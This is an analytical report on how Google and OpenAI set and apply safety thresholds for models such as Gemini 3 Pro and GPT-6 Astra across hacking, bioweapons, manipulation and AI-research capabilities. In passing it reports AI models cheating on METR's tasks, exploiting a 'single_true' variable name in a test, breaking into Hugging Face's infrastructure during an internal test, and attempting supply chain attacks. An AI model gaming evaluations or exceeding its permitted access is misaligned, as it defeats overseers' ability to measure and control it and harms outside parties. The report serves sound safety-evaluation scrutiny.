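Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in spring 2025, was the first model to reach the alert threshold for hacking. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, reached it too. Google concluded that both models were below the critical level. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges.

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges. Google gave its models between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. On two challenges the model found an unintended shortcut, but Google counted them because its experts judged that the model could probably have solved them properly. Both choices make the score less likely to underestimate the model. With only one hard challenge left unsolved, the set could barely measure further progress.

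Google had expected this and built 13 harder challenges, each simulating a full attack in which the model has to break in, explore the network and break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none from start to finish, and Google gave this as its main reason for placing the model below the critical level. Outside testers found that the model was faster than people at some tasks but struggled with hard ones.

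The result is informative but not conclusive. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete 20 percent of such attacks would fail all 13 about one time in 18. Google called the results preliminary and did not publish what score on the new challenges would have indicated that the model had reached the critical level.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, and Google tested it further because earlier models had reached the alert threshold. Google placed this model below the critical level too, but this time didn't publish a score. It did report that the model's Deep Think mode performed considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of running the model. This matters because the critical level depends partly on how much cheaper AI makes an attack.

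By then, hacking alerts had been going off for about 11 months. If progress had gone as expected, a model should have reached the critical level by the middle of 2025, since the alert was set three months ahead of it. Google may have set the alert very cautiously, or models may have improved more slowly at full attacks than at single steps. Google also changed its assessment method in September 2025, which may have made the critical level harder to reach.

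Google can no longer rely on the safety buffer in this field. While its models stayed below the alert threshold, the company could assume that its next models would be safe. Once a model is above the threshold, Google has to show separately that each stronger model has not reached the critical level.

### Weapons: an alert that switched off

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think also reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At first Google could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not, and reported this change of view in a single sentence.

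Gemini 3 Pro, the next model, did not reach the alert threshold, although it was in some respects more capable. It did significantly better on LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology, and improved notably on the questions about cloning DNA. Its score on a test of solving problems in virology experiments did not change significantly. Google had changed its framework since the previous model, and said the new version was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

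Part of Google's evidence for the new judgment came from experts who worked through detailed attack scenarios with the model and compared its help with what they could find on the web. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved them time. Its answers about nuclear weapons were generally accurate and usable but contained little new information. Outside testers of its chemical and biological abilities thought it might save trained people time, but found that it gave less trained people "minimal and sometimes negative" help. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial of how novices perform with AI, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's description matches the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which access to AI made little measurable difference to how many novices finished the core tasks.

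Basing an alert on likely harm is reasonable, because Google is trying to detect models that would help an attacker, and a model can know a great deal of biology without doing so. But when a company redefines an alert just after a model has set it off, outsiders cannot tell how much of the new result comes from better evidence and how much from a more lenient definition. Google could have helped by publishing how Deep Think would have fared under the new definition. The change had a limited effect in practice because Google kept its safeguards against weapons misuse as a precaution.

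### The other fields and Gemini 4

Google found that both Gemini 3 models were below every critical level. It reported that they had reached an alert threshold in only one area, hacking.

| | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | **Alert reached.** 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 full attacks | **Alert reached.** Better than Gemini 3 Pro, no score published |
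| Weapons | Accurate and occasionally usable answers, generally without enough detail | Highly accurate and usable answers, but incomplete at critical stages |
| Manipulation | Odds ratio of up to 3.6 | Odds ratio of up to 3.6 |
| AI research | 1.04 times the human reference score | 1.27 times the human reference score |
| Stealth and awareness of its situation | 1 of 4 stealth challenges, 3 of 11 awareness challenges | Similar on stealth, almost always successful on three more difficult awareness challenges |

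Google tested manipulation in an online study with 610 people. Some talked to a model that was told to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read flashcards with common arguments. On the measure with the largest effect, the odds that people changed their beliefs were 3.6 times as high with the model as with the flashcards. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google found no significant difference in how well the two models persuaded people.

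The AI research result is harder to interpret. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning problems that take people several hours each. A score of 1 matches a human-written reference solution. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google argues that because the benchmark covers only a narrow part of AI research, a model with a low score is unlikely to speed up the field. But both models beat the human reference on average and were still below the alert threshold. Google has not published that threshold, so readers cannot tell whether a score of 1.27 was close to it.

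Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public when it announced the model on September 30, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. The first finding suggests that Argon was below the critical level for accelerated research, which requires AI progress well above historical rates. Google also assessed weapons and loss of control against both critical and tracked levels. For weapons, it examined whether the model could recognize a test and deliberately underperform.

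The pace of releases now puts pressure on the testing schedule. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the general release of another Gemini 4 model on November 10. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety test results, added a third, Gemini 4 Neon, on November 18. With three models in seven weeks, the amount of testing required depends heavily on how Google decides whether a release is different enough to need a full assessment. Under its framework, versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run.

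### Whether an alert binds Google to anything

Under version 3.1, Google must assess the model and write a response plan after an alert. The plan need not include a new safeguard. If Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may consist of moving the alert threshold.

The 2024 version was worded more strictly. If a model reached the alert before suitable safeguards were ready, Google would pause development or release, or introduce additional procedures such as more precise tests. The second option let the company continue. Version 3.1 drops the explicit pause and attaches its conditions to the critical and tracked levels instead of the alert. Once a model has reached a critical level for misuse, Google may release it widely only after an internal body accepts the remaining risk and the safety case.

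Google answers that safeguards are central to most response plans and that it would move an alert threshold only to keep the margin appropriate. A good argument for allowing this is that if a threshold is too low, models will keep triggering it long before they are dangerous, and the alert will no longer distinguish one model from the next. Google has also kept up safeguards in both fields where models have triggered alerts, though outsiders cannot know which safeguards it would have used without the alerts.

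The weakness is that Google sets the threshold, interprets the results and decides whether to change the threshold. It could keep this flexibility and make its decisions easier to check by publishing each threshold before testing a model. Whenever it changes a threshold, it could also publish the old and new values and the reason.

### How much Google explains

Google DeepMind promises "full results" from its evaluations in its safety reports. The Gemini 3 Pro report gives many scores and explains how the company ran its tests, but it gives much less detail about how Google judged risk from those scores. Google did not name the outside testers, publish the cost estimates behind the hacking level or give the score that triggers the hacking alert.

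Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the first model to reach one of its alert thresholds, before publishing the model card, the document in which it summarizes a model's abilities, limits and safety results. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had promised to be open about its risk assessments. On April 2, 2025, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) reported that the company still had not published the card a week later.

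Google's framework does not require it to tell anyone outside the company about an alert. Google aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards have not dealt with. Even then, it may limit what it shares to protect confidential or sensitive information.

The company says it relies on judgment because the science of assessing AI risk is still developing. For weapons, it describes a "holistic, expert-led decision" that draws on several kinds of evidence. The science is still developing, as the company says, but experts can explain a judgment without reducing it to a formula. The Argon report is more than 90 pages long, several times the length of the Gemini 3 Pro report, and has separate sections on threat models, test methods and conclusions for most fields.

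## How OpenAI set pass marks for GPT-6 Astra's biology and AI-research tests

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for its user. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reported no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. Anthropic had taken a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier.

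### Two precautionary ratings

ChatGPT agent's results were mixed. It did no better than earlier models on virology questions. It beat them on questions about laboratory protocols but scored below the median expert. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave it ten hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. Seven outside specialists each spent three to five hours with a version built to avoid refusing. They thought it answered questions about as well as a specialist, but some of its errors could have set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

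OpenAI reasoned that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that several gains that each looked minor could together carry a model across it. Such gains were also the weak point in Anthropic's case for keeping Opus 4 below its next level. OpenAI's argument is incomplete too, because it gives a reason to act at some point in a series of small gains but doesn't identify which model should prompt the action.

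Three weeks later OpenAI extended the High rating to GPT-5, on weaker evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again reported no definitive evidence and described the model as "on the cusp". SecureBio found it broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had not rated High. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the rating mainly to prepare for later, more capable updates. It had already built the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, so applying them to another model probably took little extra work.

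### Where the pass marks come from

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it Critical for hacking but High in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for that biology level. They focus on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge because OpenAI believes these are among the main obstacles for novices. Tacit knowledge is what people learn by doing laboratory work and seldom write down.

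A score of 50 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are, so OpenAI compares models with human experts. On three of the tests, it sets the pass mark at the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, which separates the top fifth of the experts from the rest.

| Test | Questions | Pass mark | Source of the mark | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
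|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 322 | 31% | 80th percentile of 36 virologists | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | Experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Troubleshooting | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The virology pass mark is low because the test is hard. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. The virologists averaged 22.1 percent. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8 percent, and OpenAI rounded that score up to estimate the 80th percentile.

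Astra's lead of almost 25 points on this test is far too large to be chance, since the standard error is about 2.8 points. Its lead on the troubleshooting test is less certain. If the 156 questions were independent, the standard error would be 4 points and Astra would be three standard errors above the pass mark. But OpenAI's experts wrote three questions about each of 52 procedures, and a model that gets one of the three right may well get the others right too. In the extreme case, where all three answers always match, the test has only 52 independent items, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 35 to 62 percent, which includes the pass mark. Counting refusals as right would lift the whole interval above the pass mark.

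The pass marks are also uncertain, because OpenAI tested so few people. Even if it had drawn its 12 troubleshooting experts at random from the whole profession, there would be a 7 percent chance (0.8^12) that none were in the top fifth, which would make the mark too low. There would be about the same chance that five or more were, which would make it too high.

OpenAI used a stricter standard for the tacit knowledge test. It took the experts' most common answer to each question, and these answers were right 80 percent of the time. Pooled answers usually beat individual ones because people's separate mistakes tend to cancel out. In 2025, OpenAI had reported that the 80th-percentile expert scored 63 percent on this test. If it had used the 80th percentile here as well, Astra would have narrowly passed, even with its refusals counted as wrong.

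OpenAI has also changed how it describes some of these figures. It described 54 percent on the protocol test as the experts' consensus score in 2025 and as their 80th percentile in 2026. It described the virologists' 22.1 percent as a median in the GPT-5 card and as a mean in the Astra card. The pass marks may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without the experts' individual scores.

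### Counting refusals

On the tacit knowledge test, Astra's result depends on how OpenAI treats refusals. The two scores in the table correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers out of 60. The difference is 16 questions that Astra refused or answered only in part, which OpenAI counts as correct in its refusal-adjusted score.

Astra needed 48 correct answers to pass, so it would have had to get at least 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Random guessing among four options would have given it about four correct answers, for a total score of 70 percent. If it had done as well on the refused questions as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86 percent, so it seems likely that it would have passed unless the refused questions were much harder than the rest.

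OpenAI's method gives an upper bound on ability because it counts refusals as correct, so a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. A low score is useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold, since a model that fails even with refusals counted as correct probably lacks the knowledge. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model has reached the threshold. The method can also make a more cautious model look more knowledgeable. Astra refused more often than its predecessors on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to this.

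Testing a version of the model that does not refuse is more direct. OpenAI reported results from such a version for most of its Critical-level tests, but relied on the adjustment for the High level.

### When the tests disagree

OpenAI counted three passes out of four and concluded that, as a precaution, it should treat Astra as High. It has not published a rule for combining the tests, and its other decisions don't suggest that it follows a fixed rule. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two less capable models in the same family, each passed only two of the four tests on their unadjusted scores, and OpenAI rated both High. ChatGPT agent would have fallen short of the current pass marks on protocols and tacit knowledge.

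The choice of rule matters. Suppose that each test has a 10 percent chance of passing a model that is really below the threshold and an 80 percent chance of passing one that is above it. If the four tests err independently, the possible rules perform as follows:

| Passes needed for a High rating | Models below the threshold rated High | Models above the threshold rated High |
|---|---|---|
| One | 34% | 99.8% |
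| Two | 5% | 97% |
| Three | 0.4% | 82% |
| Four | 0.01% | 41% |

If a model is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule is to treat the model as above the threshold after only one pass. Requiring three passes would miss almost one dangerous model in five.

OpenAI's tests overlap, which weakens the case for requiring all four. That rule would make sense if each test measured a separate skill that an attacker needed. Much of the disagreement between the tests comes from the human scores used to set the pass marks. Astra scored similarly on the protocol questions (41 percent) and the troubleshooting questions (48 percent), but the pass marks were much further apart, at 54 and 36.4 percent. Experts probably found the troubleshooting questions harder because they concern unpublished procedures that other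 scientists had adapted for their own use, while the protocol questions concern well-known published ones.

The tests could also all be wrong in the same direction, because all of them are written. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that good written answers may not help novices much in practice. OpenAI accepts that further laboratory studies could overturn its High rating.

OpenAI thinks that models may have saturated the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting tests and is considering retiring both. If it does, Astra would be left with one pass and one failure.

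### Experts as the comparison

OpenAI's High threshold is about how much a model helps novices, but its pass marks show whether the model answers questions better than most experts. A model that performed only as well as an average scientist could still help a novice a lot.

On the protocol test, the median expert scored 42 percent. If OpenAI had set the pass mark there, Astra would have passed with refusals counted as right and missed by less than a point with them counted as wrong, so its one clear failure would have been a borderline result. The 80th percentile may be too high a pass mark for a test meant to warn of danger to novices.

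There is a reasonable case for a high mark, though. By August 2025, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the typical virologist on the virology test, so a mark at that level would not have distinguished between them. A model may also need to score very well on written tests before it helps much in a laboratory. But OpenAI has not shown how much better than an average expert a model has to be. It could test this by giving the same questions to novices with and without the model, then checking whether those whose scores improved most also did better in the laboratory.

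### Pass marks for the Critical level

A model can reach the Critical level in biology by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent. OpenAI considers biological design one of the main obstacles to this, so it tests how well models predict the results of experiments. Three of the four tests are new and use unpublished data, so models can't look up the answers.

| What the model predicts | Measure | Pass mark | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
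|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used to deliver genes package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| How changes to a human protein affect its function | Share of variation explained | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| How well viruses enter the cells of different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves | Prediction error, lower is better | 9.40 | 11.35 | 12.58 |

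Astra missed all four marks, even though OpenAI reported the score of whichever version came closest. It did clearly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, only on the protein test.

OpenAI based the first mark on advice from its own and outside experts. For the three new tests, it held several rounds of internal discussion and surveyed 14 outside experts. It also used a statistical baseline for the evolution test. OpenAI calls setting these three marks "difficult" and its approach preliminary. It does not report how much the experts disagreed, which matters because a mark of 0.60 is much more convincing if nearly all of them proposed something close to it than if it is a compromise between 0.3 and 0.9.

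In the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI justified setting such marks fairly high by saying that biological experiments are expensive and involve many steps, so one unreliable step can ruin a whole project. OpenAI expects a model to help substantially only once it succeeds often at each step. This is plausible for someone with few resources, but a well-equipped team could run more experiments to make up for a model's mistakes, so it might benefit from a model that scores well below the mark.

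The first test may also have a ceiling. GPT-5.5 scored 0.528 on it, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.529, Astra 0.528 and GPT-6 Sol 0.534. Models may have stopped improving at this task, or the data may be too noisy for anyone to do much better. If the highest achievable score is below 0.600, no model will set off the warning, however capable. OpenAI could settle this by publishing the best score that specialised software can reach on the same data.

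Failing all four tests can still be good evidence against a Critical rating, because a model that lacks one necessary ability cannot reach that level. A workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders helped OpenAI define five obstacles: having a creative idea, designing something new, working in a laboratory, handling the practical operation and automating the laboratory. All four tests concern design, so they are relevant to whether Astra could help an expert create a new agent. They are not relevant to whether it could reach Critical the other way, by making an agent without people, because that may require no new design.

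SecureBio's results were also less uniform than OpenAI's. Astra did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens and worse on SecureBio's hardest general biology questions. But the two versions of Astra SecureBio tested were the first models to produce workable protein designs within its limits on time and computing power. Some design ability may therefore be improving in ways that OpenAI's four tests barely measure.

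### The tests OpenAI retired

OpenAI retired two older tests for the Critical level and reported Astra's results on them one last time. One test gave a model five candidate proteins and asked which would bind to a target. Exactly one was correct each time, but OpenAI did not tell the model this. Staff who read the transcripts found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred that there was only one correct answer from a variable name in the test's software that included "single_true".

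This clue could have inflated scores considerably. When exactly one of five answers is right, guessing at random and using the clue gives an average score of 20 percent, and the pass mark was only 30 percent. Astra scored zero, so it evidently gained nothing from the clue. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent. Because both scores are below that 20 percent, they are hard to interpret as a measure of biological knowledge.

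In the other retired test, models competed against a freely available program at designing DNA sequences. The pass mark was a 90 percent win rate, and Astra won 11.27 percent of the time. The grading was weak because it relied on other software to predict how well each design would work, and nobody checked the predictions in a laboratory. A model could have raised its score by learning to exploit that software's mistakes.

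There is little sign that OpenAI made these changes to avoid an unwelcome result. It had been working on the replacements before it began testing Astra, and the model scored below the mark on both the old and the new tests.

### The missing pass mark for AI research

OpenAI rated Astra below High for AI self-improvement, its name for the ability to automate AI research. This means it judged the model less useful to its researchers than a strong engineer would be. OpenAI used five tests. The one closest to an engineer's work measures whether a model can find and fix 41 bugs from the company's own research that took experienced researchers hours or days to solve.

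Astra solved 32 of the 41, or 78.05 percent. OpenAI reports that this was below its indicative threshold for High, but does not state the threshold in the text. It did not state one in its account of GPT-5.6 Sol's results either, and it gave GPT-5 a different set of tests.

With only 41 bugs, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 65 to 91 percent. How close the call was therefore depends heavily on the missing number:

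| If the pass mark was | Bugs needed to pass | Chance that a model with a true success rate at the mark solves 32 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33 | 44% |
| 85% | 35 | 15% |
| 90% | 37 | 2% |

With a pass mark of 80 percent, Astra would have failed by one bug, and the result would have been almost no evidence of whether its true ability was above or below the mark. The mark would have had to be about 90 percent for the test alone to show clearly that Astra was below it.

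In an appendix added to the system card three weeks after the release, OpenAI describes Astra's debugging score as below the Critical threshold, but the main text and the overall rating both refer to High. The appendix wording is probably a slip. However, the two levels are far apart, since Critical means fully automated AI research, and OpenAI did not publish a number that would show which threshold it meant.

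OpenAI gives no pass marks in the text for the other four tests, which cover writing fast code for the company's own hardware, training a small language model, improving an existing model and solving machine-learning problems. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol at training a small model, but OpenAI says this does not show that Astra could run a full-scale training project. Without pass marks, readers cannot tell what results on these tests would have changed the rating.

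### Replacing tests that have become too easy

OpenAI had introduced these five tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. It gave two good reasons for changing its tests: models were beginning to saturate an older one that used software tasks, and another contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions.

But a company can postpone a High rating indefinitely if it treats each test its models master as too easy and replaces it with a harder one. In AI research, OpenAI dropped the saturated test and kept Astra's rating below High, whereas in biology it counted Astra's passes on two possibly saturated tests towards a High rating.

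The difference may be justified. A model can be excellent at self-contained software tasks and still be a poor substitute for an engineer who plans work over several weeks, so success on the old test may only have shown that the test was too narrow. To show this, a company has to report whether its models passed the old mark before it retired the test, and run at least one model on both the old and new tests. OpenAI did this for the biology tests it retired, but its report on GPT-5.6 Sol gives results on the new AI-research tests with no corresponding results on the old ones.

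Sol's use inside OpenAI offers another way to check the rating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how a researcher gave Sol a loosely worded request to run the later stages of another model's training. Sol found the right settings, chose the hardware and started the job. An OpenAI employee later clarified that most of the settings came from Sol's own training and that Sol had only adapted them. Even so, he estimated the work would have taken two staff researchers about two extra weeks.

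That sounds like something a strong engineer might do for a colleague, yet OpenAI rated both Sol and Astra, a more capable model, below High. One success chosen for a product launch does not show that every researcher gets this much help. OpenAI could measure this help more directly by recording how often its researchers give the model such jobs, how often it succeeds and how much time they spend correcting it.

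The available outside assessment concerns the Critical level, so it does not settle whether these models have reached High. METR (2026) judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. METR had tried to estimate the model's time horizon, but Sol cheated on so many tasks that little usable data remained. Excluding the attempts in which Sol cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not consider it robust. METR instead based its judgment on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

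## GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating for hacking ability, August to September 2026

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for hacking, the model's highest rating in any area. As recently as January 2026, the company had not rated any model even High for hacking.

### From a warning to a first High rating

Capture-the-flag contests, a common test of hacking skill, have players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. On OpenAI's version, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76 percent that November. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 10, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it expected the trend to continue and was planning "as though each new model could reach" High.

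OpenAI was planning for a possibility, but Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) made it sound more definite. OpenAI gave no probability or date, so nobody can score its warning as a forecast.

Eight weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out. The High rating that followed the warning was therefore a precaution, much like the company's first High rating in biology.

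OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced flaws, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It had a benchmark for each skill and considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, whereas the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency.

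The change in consistency was small. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on the benchmark that OpenAI associates with this skill, and its predecessor scored 87 percent. Each model attempted 34 challenges three times. Even if all 102 attempts were independent, each score would have a standard error of about three points, so the difference could easily be chance. The improvement was clearer on simulated networks, where the new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 tries and its predecessor completed 8. But the new model solved none of a separate set of multi-stage attacks when the security company Irregular tested it for OpenAI.

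OpenAI also gave a High rating to GPT-5.6 Sol, and later to the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. By September 2026 it had retired the capture-the-flag contest and the consistency benchmark because its models had saturated them.

### The provisional finding of August 7

OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and test results that were only a few days old.

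A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first condition is that it can, "without human intervention", produce "functional zero-day exploits" of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw the software's makers do not yet know about. The second condition is that the model can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

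OpenAI acted on the provisional finding immediately, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and encryption of the model's weights. OpenAI already required automated monitors when its strongest models used tools in training or tests, and it now required them whenever anyone ran Astra with tools. If a monitor raises a highest-priority alert, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

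OpenAI told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios said this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of hacking risks.

### Two sets of pauses

OpenAI also paused work that summer because of an accident. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, its models broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests for the test. It identified them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model; Astra was not involved.

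| | After the Hugging Face incident | After the provisional finding on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI paused | First, research runs in which its top models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Then, for two weeks, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release, including some of Astra's training | Work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules |
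| When it resumed | Research runs one by one; the training after two weeks | One by one; many were still on hold on August 18 |

OpenAI's accounts do not fully separate the incident from the evidence about Astra. On August 18 OpenAI gave both as reasons for slowing down, but on September 1 it linked the two-week pause only to the incident. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, until August 28.

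OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify the delays.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework is debatable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the framework as a commitment to pause development once a model reached Critical, but OpenAI paused only the work that broke its new rules. This is arguably consistent with the text, which calls for a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards, since OpenAI announced its new safeguards together with the Critical rating. On that reading, though, the promise is weak, because a company can keep it by writing new rules and continuing all the work that already meets them. Some journalists thought the measures modest. eWeek's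 *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* called the pause "narrower than the word implies", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

### The evidence for the September rating

On September 1, OpenAI found that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it had previously been unable to rule out. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerns the flaw-finding condition.

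Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest part of the evidence. The benchmark gives a model 41 known flaws with their descriptions and fixes, so even an uncontaminated score of 100 percent would not show that the model can find flaws nobody has told it about. OpenAI also had direct evidence of contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

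OpenAI limited the 20-item replacement to flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. It reports that Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no scores in the text. The more important result for the Critical rating is that Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. These exploits fit the phrase "functional zero-day exploits", but two cases in one kind of software do not amount to "many" systems.

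A second internal test had 22 targets, modelled on software that OpenAI uses to run code, read files and filter network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra broke 10 of the targets and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. The test broadens the evidence, but each target was a single component. OpenAI says that its security does not depend on such components because stronger barriers surround them, so the result is weak evidence about Astra's ability to break "hardened" systems.

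The most important evidence comes from trials that OpenAI's security experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, standard research tools, web access and a goal, and let it run up to 64 helper agents. The experts watched for safety problems and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

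In a similar trial on an operating system with strengthened protections, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours. Together the trials match the terms "functional zero-day exploits", "hardened" and "real-world". They also very nearly match "without human intervention", since the only substantial intervention was the request to attack a harder version of the browser.

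### What "hardened" and "many" have to mean

Irregular's tests of Astra seem to contradict this. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol but no success against "fully hardened targets".

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| Easy challenges | 14% | 63% |
| Medium challenges | 15% | 30% |
| Hard challenges | 17% | 39% |
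| Elite challenges | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evading detection, average success | 51% | 52% |

Irregular's browser test was also easier than OpenAI's in one respect. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, so the attack that Astra found there would not have been enough to take over an ordinary user's computer.

The disagreement is unlikely to be due to chance. If OpenAI's two targets and Irregular's seven Elite challenges were all equally hard, and Astra succeeded on two of the nine, the probability that both successes would be on OpenAI's targets is 1 in 36. The probability would be higher if OpenAI also ran trials that failed and did not report them. OpenAI mentions "several" trials but describes only two.

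A difference in targets or test conditions is more likely. Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet, whereas OpenAI's experts let Astra search the web and run dozens of helpers for more than 40 hours in the browser trial. If that explains the gap, OpenAI's result should carry more weight, because one confirmed success proves that an ability exists even if other tests did not bring it out. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* warned against conflating the two sets of results.

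Astra's failure on all seven Elite challenges is also weaker evidence of limited ability than it may seem, because a model that could solve a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6 percent of the time. Irregular also sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and its predictions were imperfect, since Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones.

The rest of the disagreement is about what "hardened" means. It could mean that a product has the protections its makers normally ship, or that it has the most secure configuration a skilled defender can build. The browser and the operating system clearly meet the first, weaker standard. If Irregular's "fully hardened" is the right standard, its results count against the rating.

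OpenAI has not published a definition, and its descriptions of High and Critical overlap. In December 2025 it described High as including zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems". In February it defined High partly by attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". In September it described Critical as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems", which could be mistaken for the December description of High.

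The requirement of "many" is harder to meet. OpenAI has described success on two hardened products. Adding the components in its internal test and Irregular's discoveries in phones, databases and a browser brings the total well above ten, but most of those were not hardened. OpenAI therefore had to infer from two products that the model could break many others. This is a reasonable inference, because attackers and researchers have spent decades looking for flaws in browsers and operating systems, and a model that can break both can probably break many systems that have had less scrutiny. But OpenAI has not shown that it can. It could have tested the inference by choosing ten hardened products in advance and reporting every result.

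It is also unclear whether a browser is a "critical system". The phrase suggests power grids and banks, which OpenAI's published evidence does not cover. But OpenAI used three disasters to plan its safeguards, and one of them is an attack that spreads by itself through a widely deployed system. Flaws in browsers or operating systems could make such an attack possible.

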